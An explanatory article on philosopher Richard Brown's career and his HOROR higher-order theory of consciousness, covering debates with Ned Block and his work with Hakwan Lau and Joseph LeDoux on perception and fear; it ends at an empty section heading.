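# Richard Brown: philosopher of consciousness at the City University of New York

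## Who is Richard Brown, and what tradition was he trained in?

Richard Brown is a professor of philosophy at LaGuardia Community College, a two-year college of the City University of New York (CUNY). He works on consciousness and defends the higher-order approach, the view that an experience is conscious because the person having it is in some way aware of having it. His version is the HOROR theory ("higher-order representation of a representation"). He has also written with the neuroscientists Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux and founded the Online Consciousness Conference.

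### Career

Brown went back to college at 24 and decided to pursue philosophy after taking an introductory course in his first semester. In a 2012 interview with Richard Marshall in 3:AM Magazine, he said that he had been interested in physics for years, but that his real interest was in metaphysical questions about space, time and the place of human beings in a natural world.

Brown began his graduate training in laboratories. According to his CV, he worked from 2000 to 2002 in Mark Geisler's psychophysiology laboratory at San Francisco State University, where he also taught critical thinking. The laboratory work used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One project measured responses to the Hermann grid, a lattice in which grey smudges seem to appear at the crossings. In 2002 and 2003 he worked in James Chrobak's laboratory at the University of Connecticut,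 where he operated on rats so that the researchers could record from the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, while the animals were awake and moving.

He then moved to New York and taught at Brooklyn College, as an adjunct from 2003 and as a full-time visiting instructor from 2005 to 2007. LaGuardia hired him as an instructor in 2007. In 2008 he finished his doctorate in philosophy, with a concentration in cognitive science, at the CUNY Graduate Center and became an assistant professor at LaGuardia. He became an associate professor in 2011 and a full professor in 2015. He has taught logic, ethics and neuroscience there, including neuroscience laboratory sessions. The CUNY Graduate Center also lists him on the faculty of its master's programme in cognitive neuroscience.

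The mixture shows in an early paper, "What is a Brain State?", which Brown presented as a poster in 2005 and published in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2006. Philosophers who hold that a pain or a sensation of red is identical to a brain state need to explain what counts as a brain state, and Brown treated that as a separate question. He returned to it in a 2012 book chapter, "The Brain and its States".

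Some bibliographies mistakenly combine his work with that of Richard O. Brown, who wrote on colour perception. Philosophie.ch, for instance, lists the philosopher's 2010 article on arguments against physicalism with Richard O. Brown's papers on colour constancy.

At the Graduate Center, Brown studied with David Rosenthal, who had been developing a higher-order theory since the 1980s. Brown has also named Saul Kripke, Michael Devitt and Ruth Millikan among his teachers in the philosophy of language, but he has spent his career explaining, defending and revising Rosenthal's theory. In *Rosenthal's Representationalism* (2022), Jacob Berger and Brown argued for reading it as a form of representationalism, the view that the conscious character of an experience is identical with some of what it represents, although Rosenthal at times seems to resist the label.

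### Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory

The thing to be explained is phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. In 3:AM, Brown gives the example of a person and a digital camera in front of an orange. Both capture the light and compute something from it, but presumably only the person experiences the colour.

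Brown wants an account of this that is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is ultimately physical. He found dualism plausible as an undergraduate but gave it up, mostly because of causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a complete physical explanation. If that principle is true and mental states cause bodily movements, then mental states must be physical. But he doesn't think a description of brain activity would by itself explain consciousness. Someone who learns which resistor connects to which capacitor still doesn't know what a computer is until they understand how the circuits store and manipulate information. Brown thinks the same is true of the brain, and that a theory of consciousness therefore has to start at the psychological level.

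Rosenthal's theory starts from the claim that mental states can occur without being conscious. In his encyclopedia entry *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) notes that before the late 19th century most thinkers took every mental state to be conscious, so explaining what makes a state mental left nothing more to explain. Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro give the usual cases against that view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title. A driver lost in conversation "comes to" after several miles with no memory of the road, yet must have been seeing it, or the car would have crashed. People with blindsight have lost part of the primary visual cortex and seem to be blind in part of the visual field, but they do remarkably well when asked to guess whether an X or an O is there.

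These cases involve a first-order representation, a mental state about the world or the body. For example, a visual state represents the bend in the road and guides the driver's hands on the wheel. What does this state lack?

Rosenthal's answer begins with what he calls the transitivity principle: a mental state is conscious only if the person in it is in some way aware of being in it. He regards this as common sense, which settles what the word "conscious" refers to before any theorising starts. Nobody would call a desire conscious if the person who had it was wholly unaware of it. A theory is higher-order if it builds on this principle and so denies that first-order representations are enough for consciousness. Rival theories include global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. Rosenthal counts that as a first-order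 theory, because a state can be available all over the brain without any awareness of the state itself.

The principle is ambiguous in a way that matters to Brown. In a 2012 review of Gennaro's book *The Consciousness Paradox*, he observed that Gennaro takes "conscious state" to mean a phenomenally conscious state, one that there is something it is like to be in. Brown wrote that they disagreed at this basic level about how to formulate the higher-order theory and what it is supposed to explain.

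The principle leaves open what kind of awareness is involved. Some theorists, following a remark by John Locke, have taken it to be a sort of inner perception. Rosenthal objects that there is no sense organ for it. On his theory, the awareness is a thought, roughly "I am in state M", where M is the first-order state. Such a thought is a higher-order representation, a mental state about another of one's own. It can specify in fine detail how the first-order state seems to the person. It must also arise without conscious inference. Suppose a man infers from a session with his psychiatrist that he must want to kill his boss. He now has a thought about his desire, but the desire may still not feel like a conscious one.

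Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought is usually not conscious, which avoids an infinite regress. If every such thought had to be conscious, each would need a further thought about it. On his account, consciously seeing a red rose requires only a visual state and an unconscious thought about that state. Sometimes a third-order thought makes the second-order one conscious, which he says is what happens in introspection, when one deliberately attends to one's own experience. Because people are rarely aware of their higher-order thoughts, nobody can confirm the theory by looking inward. Rosenthal accepts this and treats higher-order thoughts as theoretical posits, to be judged by how well they explain things.

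Rosenthal denies that explaining consciousness by awareness is circular, because "conscious" names two different properties. One is a state's being conscious. The other is a person's being conscious *of* something, which blindsight suggests can occur without conscious experience. The theory explains the first by the second. Brown illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is like having sentences in the head. The thought "I'm hungry" is about the thinker and has certain effects on the thinker's other thoughts and behaviour, and one can describe all of that without mentioning consciousness. A higher-order thought is the same sort of thing, except that it is about a mental state.

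This works only if representation can be understood independently of consciousness. John Searle, among others, thinks it can't, because he holds that mentality presupposes consciousness. If he is right, the explanation is still circular. His objection applies to every theory that explains consciousness through representation, including higher-order theories.

In this theory, a higher-order thought is distinct from the state it is about, so in principle it could misdescribe that state or describe one that doesn't exist. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and it matters for Brown's later work. Critics have treated it as a serious problem for the theory, but Rosenthal thinks that it happens and that the theory is better for allowing it. In change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in what they are looking at. They can remain aware of seeing the old feature even though there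 is good evidence that their visual system has registered the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to Rosenthal the stronger view that a suitable higher-order thought is enough for a conscious experience even when there is no first-order state for it to be about. Carruthers and Gennaro call that part of the theory optional.

### The unnoticed pain and the oaky whisky

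Brown uses a more everyday example in the 3:AM interview, where he asks the reader to imagine a person whose knee has hurt all day. During a lively discussion the person stops noticing the pain and feels no painfulness, but still limps slightly and winces. The painfulness returns when the discussion ends and the person becomes aware of the pain again. Brown thinks it is natural to say that the pain was still there during the discussion, since it was still affecting behaviour. On this view, a state is a pain because of its role, meaning its typical causes and effects and its relations to other states, but it hurts because the person is aware of being in it.

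The knee example can be described in other ways. Perhaps the knee hurt throughout, outside the focus of attention, and the talker forgot each moment as it passed. Or perhaps the limp came from bodily processing that doesn't count as pain. We would expect the limp under any of these descriptions, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Brown rejects the idea that the knee hurt all along because he can't see what it would mean for a pain to be painful for someone who is in no way aware of it. He makes the same objection to overflow, Ned Block's claim that we consciously experience more than we can access or report at a given moment. The objection is fair, but it comes close to restating the transitivity principle, so it has little force against someone who rejects that principle.

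Brown adds clinical cases. People with pain asymbolia can report what kind of pain a pinprick causes and how intense it is, yet they don't find it unpleasant and may even smile. This is good evidence that the sensory part of pain can occur without the awfulness. It is weaker evidence for unconscious pain, because these patients are aware of their pains. Brown also describes a case he heard about from Rosenthal, in which dental patients complain of pain although an anaesthetic has blocked the nerves. When the dentist explains that they can't be feeling pain, the pain goes away. Brown thinks frightened patients become aware of pressure and vibration *as* pain, which would make this an everyday example of misrepresentation.

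The whisky example adapts an argument of Rosenthal's about wine. Someone drinks a whisky, later learns the word "oaky", and finds that the same whisky now tastes different. Brown supposes that the first-order state, the taste itself, has not changed. The new concept lets the drinker become aware of that state's oakiness, which they couldn't be before. What it is like to drink the whisky has changed, and on this description the only change in the drinker is in the higher-order awareness. So higher-order awareness affects phenomenal consciousness, which makes it at least possible that such awareness is also what makes pains painful.

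Critics usually reply that the concept may have changed the taste state itself. On this view, learning the word created the oakiness, which had not been there unconsciously before. Brown finds this very strange. He grants that expectation can produce a first-order state. For example, a blindfolded initiate who expects a burn may feel burning pain when someone touches their skin with an ice cube. But the whisky drinker expects nothing in particular and has only learned a word.

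His answer deals with expectation, but concepts could affect perception in other ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers and Gennaro point to the drawing that one can see as a duck or as a rabbit, where applying a different concept reorganises what one sees. They also note that "oaky" is a concept of the drink, not of one's experience of it. A defender of Rosenthal can reply that the concept also figures in thoughts about the experience, because nobody could think "I am tasting something oaky" without it. That seems right, but both sides then predict that the whisky will taste different. It would help to know whether untrained drinkers already sort oaky whiskies from others without being able to say how, as they might if the oakiness had been in the taste all along. The ice cube example also raises a problem for Brown's dental case, because a frightened patient does expect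 pain, and that expectation might produce a real first-order pain with no misrepresentation.

Brown called the whisky argument strong, but he claimed much less for the theory as a whole. He used to say only that it "was not obviously false", meaning that it contained no blatant contradiction. Working with Lau persuaded him that there was decent experimental evidence for something like it, and by the time of the interview he was willing to say "it could be true". He thought it had the best chance of any current theory, but said he would be just as happy if it were false and some other naturalistic theory were right. He defended it partly because he had studied with Rosenthal and knew it well, and partly because he thought some critics were attacking a straw version of it. He advocated "a proliferation of theories", each worked out in detail and tested against the best evidence.

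## What is Brown's own theory of consciousness?

Brown agrees with Rosenthal that conscious experience depends on awareness of one's own mind, but he holds that the higher-order state, which provides this awareness, is itself the experience. On the usual reading of Rosenthal, the experience is instead a first-order state, such as a visual state that represents red, which becomes conscious when a higher-order thought is about it. Brown introduced his view in "The Brain and its States" (2012) as a variant of higher-order thought theory and developed it in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2015).

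### The experience of red

On Brown's account, someone having a vivid experience of red has a higher-order representation with roughly the content "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red". Brown calls this representation thought-like because it asserts something about the person. It must also seem to the person to have arisen without inference. In *A HOROR Theory for Introspective Consciousness*, Renero and Brown (2022) add that it must represent the person as being in the first-order state now.

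According to Brown, the experience is *for me* because the representation attributes the visual state to me, and it is an experience of red because the representation describes that state as a representation of red. If I were looking at a lawn, it would describe the state as a representation of green instead. My first-order states would normally differ too, but on his theory only the difference in the higher-order representation's content makes the two experiences different.

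Brown's case against first-order theories depends largely on the idea that a conscious experience is "for me". He points out that even Block accepts that some kind of awareness of an experience comes with having it. Block gives a deflationary explanation of this awareness, on which a conscious state represents itself merely because one is in it. But Block also thinks that a representation of red can occur unconsciously, so Brown asks what changes when it becomes conscious. Perhaps the relevant neurons fire more strongly, but it is hard to see why stronger firing would amount to self-representation. This is a good objection to Block's proposal, but it is weaker against someone who thinks an experience is "for me" only in the sense that I am the one having it. Brown grants that a satisfactory first-order account is possible.

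He also became more careful about the whisky argument, which he had called strong. In the 2015 paper, which uses wine instead, he concedes that a new concept might work by changing the first-order state, and claims only that the argument shows HOROR theory is not absurd.

The theory's name can mislead. Closer to Truth's *Brown's "HOROR" Higher-Order Representationalism*, an online summary, describes the higher-order state as registering that some representation exists, but not necessarily what it represents. That can't be right, because Brown needs the specific content to distinguish red from green. The summary also calls these higher-order states inferential, which contradicts his requirement that they seem non-inferential.

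Some of the summary's quotations are unreliable too. It cites the 2015 paper for a sentence about consciousness being "always tied to cognitive access", but that sentence isn't in the accepted manuscript. It also quotes Brown as writing that it will appear to one as though one has phenomenal consciousness. In the manuscript, he writes that it will appear to one that one has various mental qualities, and that this appearance is what phenomenal consciousness really is. The altered version makes him sound as if he thought consciousness were an illusion. The summary credits further quotations to a 2019 handbook chapter by Brown and Lau, but the 2019 article with that title is by Brown, Lau and LeDoux and appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

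### Which state is conscious?

Brown distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from state-consciousness, which is easily confused with it. A state is *state-conscious* if a suitable higher-order representation is about it. When someone sees red in the ordinary way, the visual state is state-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. The higher-order representation of that state is phenomenally conscious, but it is usually not state-conscious because the person has no further representation of it.

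The first-order state still has work to do. Brown thinks that it mostly explains behaviour, such as the ability to pick out red things, while the higher-order state explains what seeing red is like. He gives a childhood example in 3:AM. His sister was limping barefoot down the pavement and denied it when he pointed it out. Then she looked at her foot, saw a bee's stinger in it and started screaming. In HOROR terms, a first-order pain made her limp, and the experience of pain began when she came to represent herself as being in pain. (It could also be that the sight of the stinger made the first-order pain much worse.)

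This division is awkward for Brown, who argues against Block that a pain couldn't be painful if the person were in no way aware of being in pain. Yet on his own theory, people are usually unaware of the higher-order states that he identifies with their experiences. He accepts this, but replies that they need only be aware of themselves as seeing red or being in pain. The higher-order state gives them that awareness even if they aren't aware of the state itself. But a first-order theorist can similarly say that a visual state makes a person aware of a tomato even if the person isn't aware of the visual state. So the dispute still depends on whether experience must include awareness of oneself, and I think the transitivity principle settles less of it than it first seemed to.

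Brown admits that it is counter-intuitive to deny that a first-order pain is phenomenally conscious. He compares this to relativity, where physicists had to accept that there is no absolute simultaneity. He also accepts that the comparison helps only if the evidence for his theory turns out to be good. He doesn't think the theory depends on physicalism, since a dualist could hold that the higher-order representations are non-physical.

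### Dental fear

Dental fear, in which anaesthetised patients complain of pain, shows what the theory implies when the higher-order representation is wrong. If these patients have only first-order states of vibration and pressure but represent themselves as being in pain, HOROR theory implies that their experience is painful. They are wrong about the first-order state, but not about what the experience is like. The dentist's explanation stops the pain by changing the higher-order representation, even though the tooth is still vibrating.

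Berger and Brown, in *Conceptualizing Consciousness* (2021), list dental fear among the phenomena that a gap between mental appearance and mental reality helps to explain. But if the anaesthetic let a weak signal through, fear could instead have amplified an ordinary first-order pain, and the dentist's reassurance could then have worked like a placebo. Loggia, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Psychological State on Pain Perception in the Dental Environment*, report that negative emotions increase pain and that expecting relief underlies much of the placebo effect. To support Brown's reading, researchers would need to show that the patient had no first-order pain when they complained. *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* includes dental fear among the cases Rosenthal uses to defend his theory, and argues that his responses are inadequate.

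### When there is no first-order state

In dental fear, the patient at least has a sensation of vibration to misdescribe. The harder case is an *empty* higher-order representation, where someone represents themselves as being in pain but has no relevant first-order state.

Block's best-known objection is based on this possibility. He aimed it at what he calls ambitious higher-order theories, which try to account for phenomenal consciousness, as The Brains Blog's *Phenomenally HOT* explains. He does not object on this point to modest theories, which try only to explain state consciousness. According to Weisberg's (2011) reply, Block concluded that the higher-order approach was "defunct" and its central view "incoherent".

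An ambitious theorist says that a suitable higher-order thought is enough for a conscious experience, so a person with the empty thought "I am in pain" has a conscious pain. The same theorist says that a state is conscious only if a higher-order thought is about it. The pain can't be the conscious state, because there is no pain, and the higher-order thought can't be either, because the person has no further thought about it. By this argument, the theory implies both that there is a conscious state and that no state meets the condition for being conscious.

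The contradiction follows if empty thoughts are even possible, so it doesn't help to reply that they are rare. The theorist could deny that an empty thought produces any experience, but it would still seem to the person that they were in pain, and the theory was supposed to explain consciousness as the way one's mental life seems. Renero and Brown also draw a problem for physicalists from Block's paper. If the conscious state is the missing first-order one, it has no neural correlate.

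Brown answers that the higher-order representation is the phenomenally conscious state. It exists, it has a neural correlate, and nothing else needs to represent it. Without the first-order state, the person has exactly the same experience as they would with it, though their behaviour may differ. This removes the contradiction. Brown still allows cases where someone represents a pain that doesn't exist, and holds that the person would feel pain. Closer to Truth is therefore wrong to claim that HOROR theory avoids such cases.

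Rosenthal and Weisberg answer instead that the conscious state is the *notional* one, the state that the higher-order thought describes, whether or not it exists. Berger has argued that consciousness belongs to the person and not to any state. Berger and Brown think that choosing between these two answers and Brown's own is effectively a matter of how one prefers to use the word "consciousness". That makes HOROR theory look more like a clearer statement of Rosenthal's theory than a rival to it. Brown had similarly called HOROR the right interpretation of theories like Rosenthal's in 2015.

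In 2018 Jonathan Farrell gave a newer version of the objection. He argued that if a state is conscious, there is something it is like to be in it; that this requires the relevant feel to actually occur; and that the feel can occur only if the person is in the state. An empty higher-order thought would then put the person both in the state and not in it. Berger and Brown reject the second step using the case of Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. There is something it is like for her to see red, even though she has never had the experience. They also reject the third step, because they say a feel requires only a higher-order thought that represents the person as being in the state. Brown can also reject Farrell's starting point, because on HOROR theory the missing first-order state is not the phenomenally conscious one.

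These replies show that the theory is consistent, but they don't explain why a thought about pain should hurt. Joseph Gottlieb raised a version of this worry in 2015. Seeing an apple presents it to us in a way that merely thinking about it doesn't, and he asked how a higher-order thought could produce the experience of seeing. Berger and Brown answer that the thought describes the person as being in a *visual* state, and the experience takes its character from that description. For fine shades of colour that have no names, they appeal to comparative concepts, such as a red slightly darker than the one beside it. On the question of why any of this feels like something, they borrow a reply from Adam Pautz, who defends a first-order theory. He says that if an experience simply is a certain representation, there may be no further explanation of the identity. This reply leaves Brown no worse off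 than first-order representationalists, but the original puzzle about consciousness remains largely unsolved.

### Three kinds of higher-order theory

In a 2019 encyclopedia entry, *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, Brown classifies higher-order thought theories by how first-order and higher-order states contribute to experience. The differences are clearest in what each kind of theory implies about an empty higher-order state.

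| Kind of theory | What determines the experience | If the first-order state is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The first-order state, which becomes conscious when a higher-order thought is about it | No experience, or a contradiction if the thought is also enough for one |
| Joint-determination | Both levels: the higher-order one makes it conscious and the first-order one supplies its specific quality | A partial experience, such as seeing something or other |
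| Non-relational | The higher-order content alone | The same experience as usual |

The joint-determination row follows the version in Brown's 2015 paper, where the higher-order state works like a pointer, as in "I am in *that* state". In the encyclopedia entry, he says joint-determination theories make both contents parts of a single state, and he divides them into same-order and split-level models by how they handle misrepresentation. HOROR theory is non-relational. Like the same-order model, it places consciousness in one state, but Brown's higher-order state represents the person, not itself.

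Brown takes the joint-determination view seriously because it avoids Block's contradiction and keeps a role for the senses in what experience is like. He objects that it can't explain how pointing at an unconscious state would bring that state's redness into experience. If the redness comes from the first-order state, why is there nothing it is like to have that state when no higher-order state points at it? This is a reasonable question, but a joint-determination theorist could borrow Pautz's reply, as Berger and Brown do. Brown thinks HOROR theory has the explanatory advantage, but he leaves the decision to further philosophical and empirical work.

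### Conscious thoughts and introspection

If higher-order content determines what experience is like, it should do so for thoughts as well as sensations. In *On Whether the Higher-Order Thought Theory of Consciousness Entails Cognitive Phenomenology*, Brown and Mandik (2012) imagine a creature that has pains and thoughts, none of which has ever been conscious. The creature then acquires a higher-order thought about its pain, and the pain hurts for the first time. Next it acquires a higher-order thought about its thought that it is raining. The two higher-order thoughts work in the same way, so if the first changes what it is like to be the creature, the second should too.

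An obvious reply is that pains have sensory qualities and thoughts don't. Brown and Mandik answer that this explains why the two experiences differ, but not why there would be no experience of thinking at all. If concepts of sensations had some special power to produce feeling, then that power, rather than the higher-order theory, would explain the feeling. Because the argument is conditional, it also gives a reason to reject higher-order theories to anyone who is sure that there is nothing it is like to think that it is raining, apart from any images or inner speech. Brown and Mandik leave it open whether their conclusion is welcome or disastrous.

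With Renero, a philosopher who studies introspection, Brown replaces Rosenthal's account of introspection. They object that having a third-order thought would feel like consciously *thinking* that one sees red, whereas introspection seems to acquaint us with the redness of the experience itself. On their account, introspection occurs when one second-order representation replaces another. Both are about the same first-order states, but the new one represents the person as *experiencing* them. For example, when someone takes off their glasses and the text on a screen blurs, they usually notice that their visual experience has become blurry, rather than thinking that the screen has. Introspection can start involuntarily, as when a sharp pain draws attention, or by choice.

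This is simpler than adding a third level, but it depends on a subtle difference in content. In the 2015 paper, having an ordinary experience of red already involved representing oneself as having a visual representation. In the 2022 paper, the content of the ordinary experience is closer to "I am seeing a red round object", which leaves more for introspection to add. Renero and Brown also claim that introspection can reveal something about the nature of first-order states. It may often do so, but an introspective representation could presumably also be empty, and the person could not tell from the experience alone.

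### What would count against the theory?

In *Consciousness as Representing One's Mind* (Oxford University Press, 2025), Brown compares HOROR theory with its rivals and emphasizes empirical falsification. According to the publisher's description, it is often unclear what would count as a test of a higher-order theory. Brown also revises the classification of higher-order theories. The chapter list includes three chapters on HOROR theory, including one on its contents and one on the brain, followed by separate coverage of the "traditional" higher-order theories in non-relational and relational versions.

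HOROR theory implies that if someone's first-order state represents red while their higher-order representation describes it as green, they experience green. Lau and Brown, in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations* (2019), acknowledge that if the experience followed the first-order content instead, that would in a sense mean rejecting the higher-order approach. Empty cases, in which there is no first-order state, provide a second test. A full, specific experience in such a case would favour HOROR theory over joint determination, while a vague sense of seeing something would favour joint determination.

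Both tests require a way to identify higher-order representations that doesn't rely on what people report experiencing. Without one, a defender could answer any unwelcome result by supposing that the higher-order representation wasn't what the experimenters thought. Even a good measure wouldn't distinguish HOROR theory from Rosenthal's theory as Berger and Brown understand it, because on both theories, the neural correlate of an experience is that of the higher-order state.

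## What did he work out with Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux?

The neuroscientists Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux gave Brown experimental evidence to work with. Lau studies visual awareness and how the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contributes to it. LeDoux, of New York University, is best known for his research on how the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responds to threats.

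Lau and Brown presented "The Emperor's New Phenomenology?" at a meeting in New York in September 2011. MIT Press later published it in *Blockheads!*, a volume on Ned Block whose date is given as both 2018 and 2019.

### Seeing more than the visual system supplies

Block had argued against higher-order theories with a thought experiment about an empty higher-order state, which describes a first-order state that doesn't exist. In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown argue that something close to this happens in real people, and that first-order theories have more trouble explaining it than higher-order theories do. They take first-order representations to be activity in the early sensory areas, and higher-order representations to be activity in the prefrontal cortex and possibly the parietal cortex. Block also finds this mapping plausible.

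Their most dramatic case is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with the syndrome have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects or geometric patterns, but are otherwise mentally intact and often accept that a visual deficit causes them. In the rare form, the patient has damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Block has favoured the view that visual experience depends on feedback to V1 from other visual areas. If that were right, these patients shouldn't have visual experiences, yet they describe their hallucinations in detail.

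This is good evidence against the feedback view, and Lau and Brown say they feel most strongly about that conclusion. It is much weaker evidence for experience without any first-order representation. None of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex, and Lau and Brown themselves count the areas beyond V1 that process colour, motion and faces as early sensory areas. Activity there might be enough for a hallucinated face. They reply that Block would then have to explain what makes this activity conscious, since similar activity often occurs unconsciously. That is a fair demand, but meeting it would take only a better first-order theory.

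The laboratory evidence comes from a 2011 study by Rahnev, Maniscalco, Lau and others. They showed people striped patches called gratings, with strong contrast where people weren't attending and weak contrast where they were. The extra contrast made up for the lack of attention, so people were equally sensitive in both places, as measured by d′ ("d-prime"), which estimates how strong the signal is relative to the noise. But people more often said they saw a grating in the unattended place, whether or not one was there. When asked which way a grating tilted, they rated the unattended gratings as more visible, although they were no better at judging the tilt.

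A 2012 follow-up used brain scans to track spontaneous changes in attention. When activity in the attention areas was low, people were more confident in their answers but no more accurate, and average activity in the early visual areas was no higher.

Lau and Brown call this *inattentional inflation*. The researchers propose that people report a grating when the visual signal crosses a threshold, and that they use the same threshold for both places. Without attention, the signal fluctuates more, so it crosses the threshold more often, even when there is nothing to see. Lau and Brown count the threshold as higher-order because the brain has to track how its own visual signals behave to set it. But HOROR theory requires the brain to represent *the person* as seeing a grating, and a brain could track its signals without doing that.

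Critics, including Block, reply that people may be biased towards saying yes about unattended places without seeing anything more there. Lau and Brown answer that the visibility ratings rose too, and that the effect persisted when people were told after each trial whether they had been right. This makes a deliberate strategy unlikely, but an automatic bias in judgement could survive feedback.

Lau and Brown's everyday example is peripheral vision, which seems colourful and fairly detailed even though the eye supplies relatively little colour and detail from there. Block objects that peripheral colour vision is good when the coloured patches are large enough. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019), Brown, Lau and LeDoux reply that objects don't grow as they enter the periphery, so we still need to explain why the world looks so uniform.

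A first-order theorist could explain each case separately, by saying that the patients have some surviving visual areas, that subjects in the laboratory give biased answers, and that the brain does some filling-in at the edges of vision. Lau and Brown call this patchwork and prefer one explanation for all three. However, the cases differ enough that they might have different causes.

### Interfering with the frontal cortex

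If experience depends on the prefrontal cortex, disrupting that area should change what people experience without stopping them from using visual information. *The myth of phenomenological overflow* (Brown, 2012) describes an experiment with this result. Lau showed people barely visible stimuli and disrupted their prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. They could tell the stimuli apart as well as before but were less certain that they had seen anything. Brown concludes that the first-order state guided their answers even though they were not aware of it.

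Brown cites a 2006 paper by Lau and Richard Passingham for this, but that paper was a brain-imaging study, and his description seems to combine it with separate work on magnetic stimulation. Brown and colleagues do cite stimulation studies in which disrupting the prefrontal cortex affected people's judgements about their own performance.

Block accepts the result but thinks people still had the experience and couldn't report it only because the pulses stopped them from accessing it. The experiment can't settle this, because both views predict the same answers. Brown's reasoning also has a gap, since being less sure that one saw something isn't the same as having no experience of it.

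Another worry is that prefrontal activity reflects the act of reporting. Some imaging studies that directed attention away from the stimulus found no link between higher-order activity and conscious perception. Brown and colleagues answer that more sensitive methods have detected prefrontal involvement even when people didn't have to report anything.

### Overflow

Block's reply about the magnetic pulses depends on overflow, the claim that we experience more than we can access. His classic evidence is an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed twelve letters in three rows of four. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. If a tone sounded just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report, they could name the letters in that row. Block infers that they had experienced all twelve specific letters.

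In later experiments from Amsterdam, people saw a ring of rectangles and then, after an interval, a second ring in which one rectangle might have turned. Without a cue, they could keep track of at most four orientations. They did much better if a line pointed to the relevant rectangle during the interval, even up to six seconds after the first ring. They said they were relying on their visual experience, and Block sees no reason to disbelieve them. He finds it hard to picture what their experience would have been like without the specific orientations.

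Brown answers with Rosenthal's account. The first-order state represents every letter, but the higher-order state represents it only as some letters in a grid. The experience is like seeing something blurred, and the cue lets people draw on detail that had been unconscious. On this account, people are right that they saw all the letters, but they didn't consciously see which letters they were. Block and Rosenthal both accept that the visual system holds more information than people can report, but they disagree about whether the extra information is conscious.

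Lau and Brown instead suggest that people represent themselves as *vividly* seeing the identity of every letter, without representing what those identities are. This conflicts with the comparison to blurred vision. It is also hard to say what such an experience would be like, since it is unclear how someone could vividly see which letter is in each position without seeming to see any particular letter.

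By 2014 Brown's position was more flexible. In *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, he argues that Block's evidence concerns only working memory, the small store of information that we hold in mind for a task. A higher-order theory can allow experience to be richer than working memory, as long as the higher-order thoughts are equally rich. It can also allow experience to be sparse, but it rules out experience without a suitable higher-order thought. Block's results therefore can't count for or against the theory. And if higher-order thoughts can be so rich, it is no longer obvious that they fit in a prefrontal system that Lau and Brown describe as having low capacity.

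Block also argues that unconscious memory is too weak to explain the Amsterdam results. In one study he cites, people could compare an almost or completely invisible grating with another shown up to five seconds later, but they did far worse than people in the Amsterdam experiments. Brown replies that the Amsterdam participants consciously saw the rectangles and were unaware only of some of their properties, much as someone might see a box through a dirty window but be unable to read the writing on the box. This seems a fair reply, because memory for a visible object could well be stronger than memory for an invisible one. But it doesn't show that the participants were unaware of those properties.

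Newer experiments have not ended the dispute. Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher, in *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus*, report that people could judge the variety of colours in an array of letters while memorising other letters, and they take this to support overflow. According to *No watershed for overflow* (2016), the two sides can agree about what information people have in such experiments and still disagree about which of it is conscious, and the same is true of Brown's arguments.

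### From a snake to felt fear

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, distinguish the feeling of fear from the bodily reactions that go with it. Neuroscientists often attribute both to a "fear circuit" centred on the amygdala, but LeDoux and Brown argue that the amygdala belongs to a *defensive survival circuit*, which detects threats and triggers reactions such as freezing without requiring consciousness. They use "fear" only for the conscious feeling.

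They point out that people's reports of fear match their bodily reactions poorly, which would be surprising if one circuit produced both. Threatening images that people deny seeing can activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions without any reported fear. The best evidence comes from people with amygdala damage, who can still feel afraid although their bodily responses to threats are impaired. This suggests that fear doesn't require the amygdala, but it doesn't rule out that amygdala activity could produce a feeling by itself. A first-order theorist could also say that people who report no fear have a feeling they can't access.

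Suppose a walker comes across a snake. On LeDoux and Brown's account, the feeling of fear arises as follows:

1. The visual cortex represents the snake, and the brain's memory systems add what the walker knows about snakes.
2. The "general networks of cognition", which include parts of the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex, combine this information in working memory. The result is a higher-order representation, but it is still unconscious.
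3. A further higher-order representation of that one makes the walker aware that something dangerous is there. LeDoux and Brown call this *noetic* awareness, a term from the psychologist Endel Tulving for awareness of facts.
4. If the representation includes the walker's knowledge of themselves, the awareness becomes *autonoetic*, and they experience the danger as a danger to them.

This isn't yet fear, because someone can also be aware that they themselves are looking at a pencil. Meanwhile, the amygdala raises arousal in the brain and prepares the body, and both changes affect the cortical networks. The racing heart and the sight of the snake match the walker's *fear schema*, their learned knowledge of dangerous situations and how people react to them. When the schema becomes part of the higher-order representation, the walker feels afraid. LeDoux and Brown think people can also have existential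 fears when no survival circuit is active. They predict that damage to these circuits would mute fear but not eliminate it.

This adds a layer to Brown's own theory. In his 2015 paper, a suitable higher-order representation of a visual state is itself the experience. In the paper with LeDoux, the first higher-order representation is unconscious, and the experience requires a second one. Brown and LeDoux also call this version HOROR theory.

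LeDoux and Brown also conclude that there are no unconscious emotions and that nobody can be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. In *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, Engelen and Mennella (2023) describe a rival theory, based on the global workspace, in which emotional representations can be unconscious and someone can act angry without feeling angry. LeDoux and Brown could accept that people sometimes act this way but deny that they are angry, so part of the disagreement is about what "emotion" means. Engelen and Mennella think the evidence so far only partly justifies how confidently some theories define the word.

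### Do other animals feel fear?

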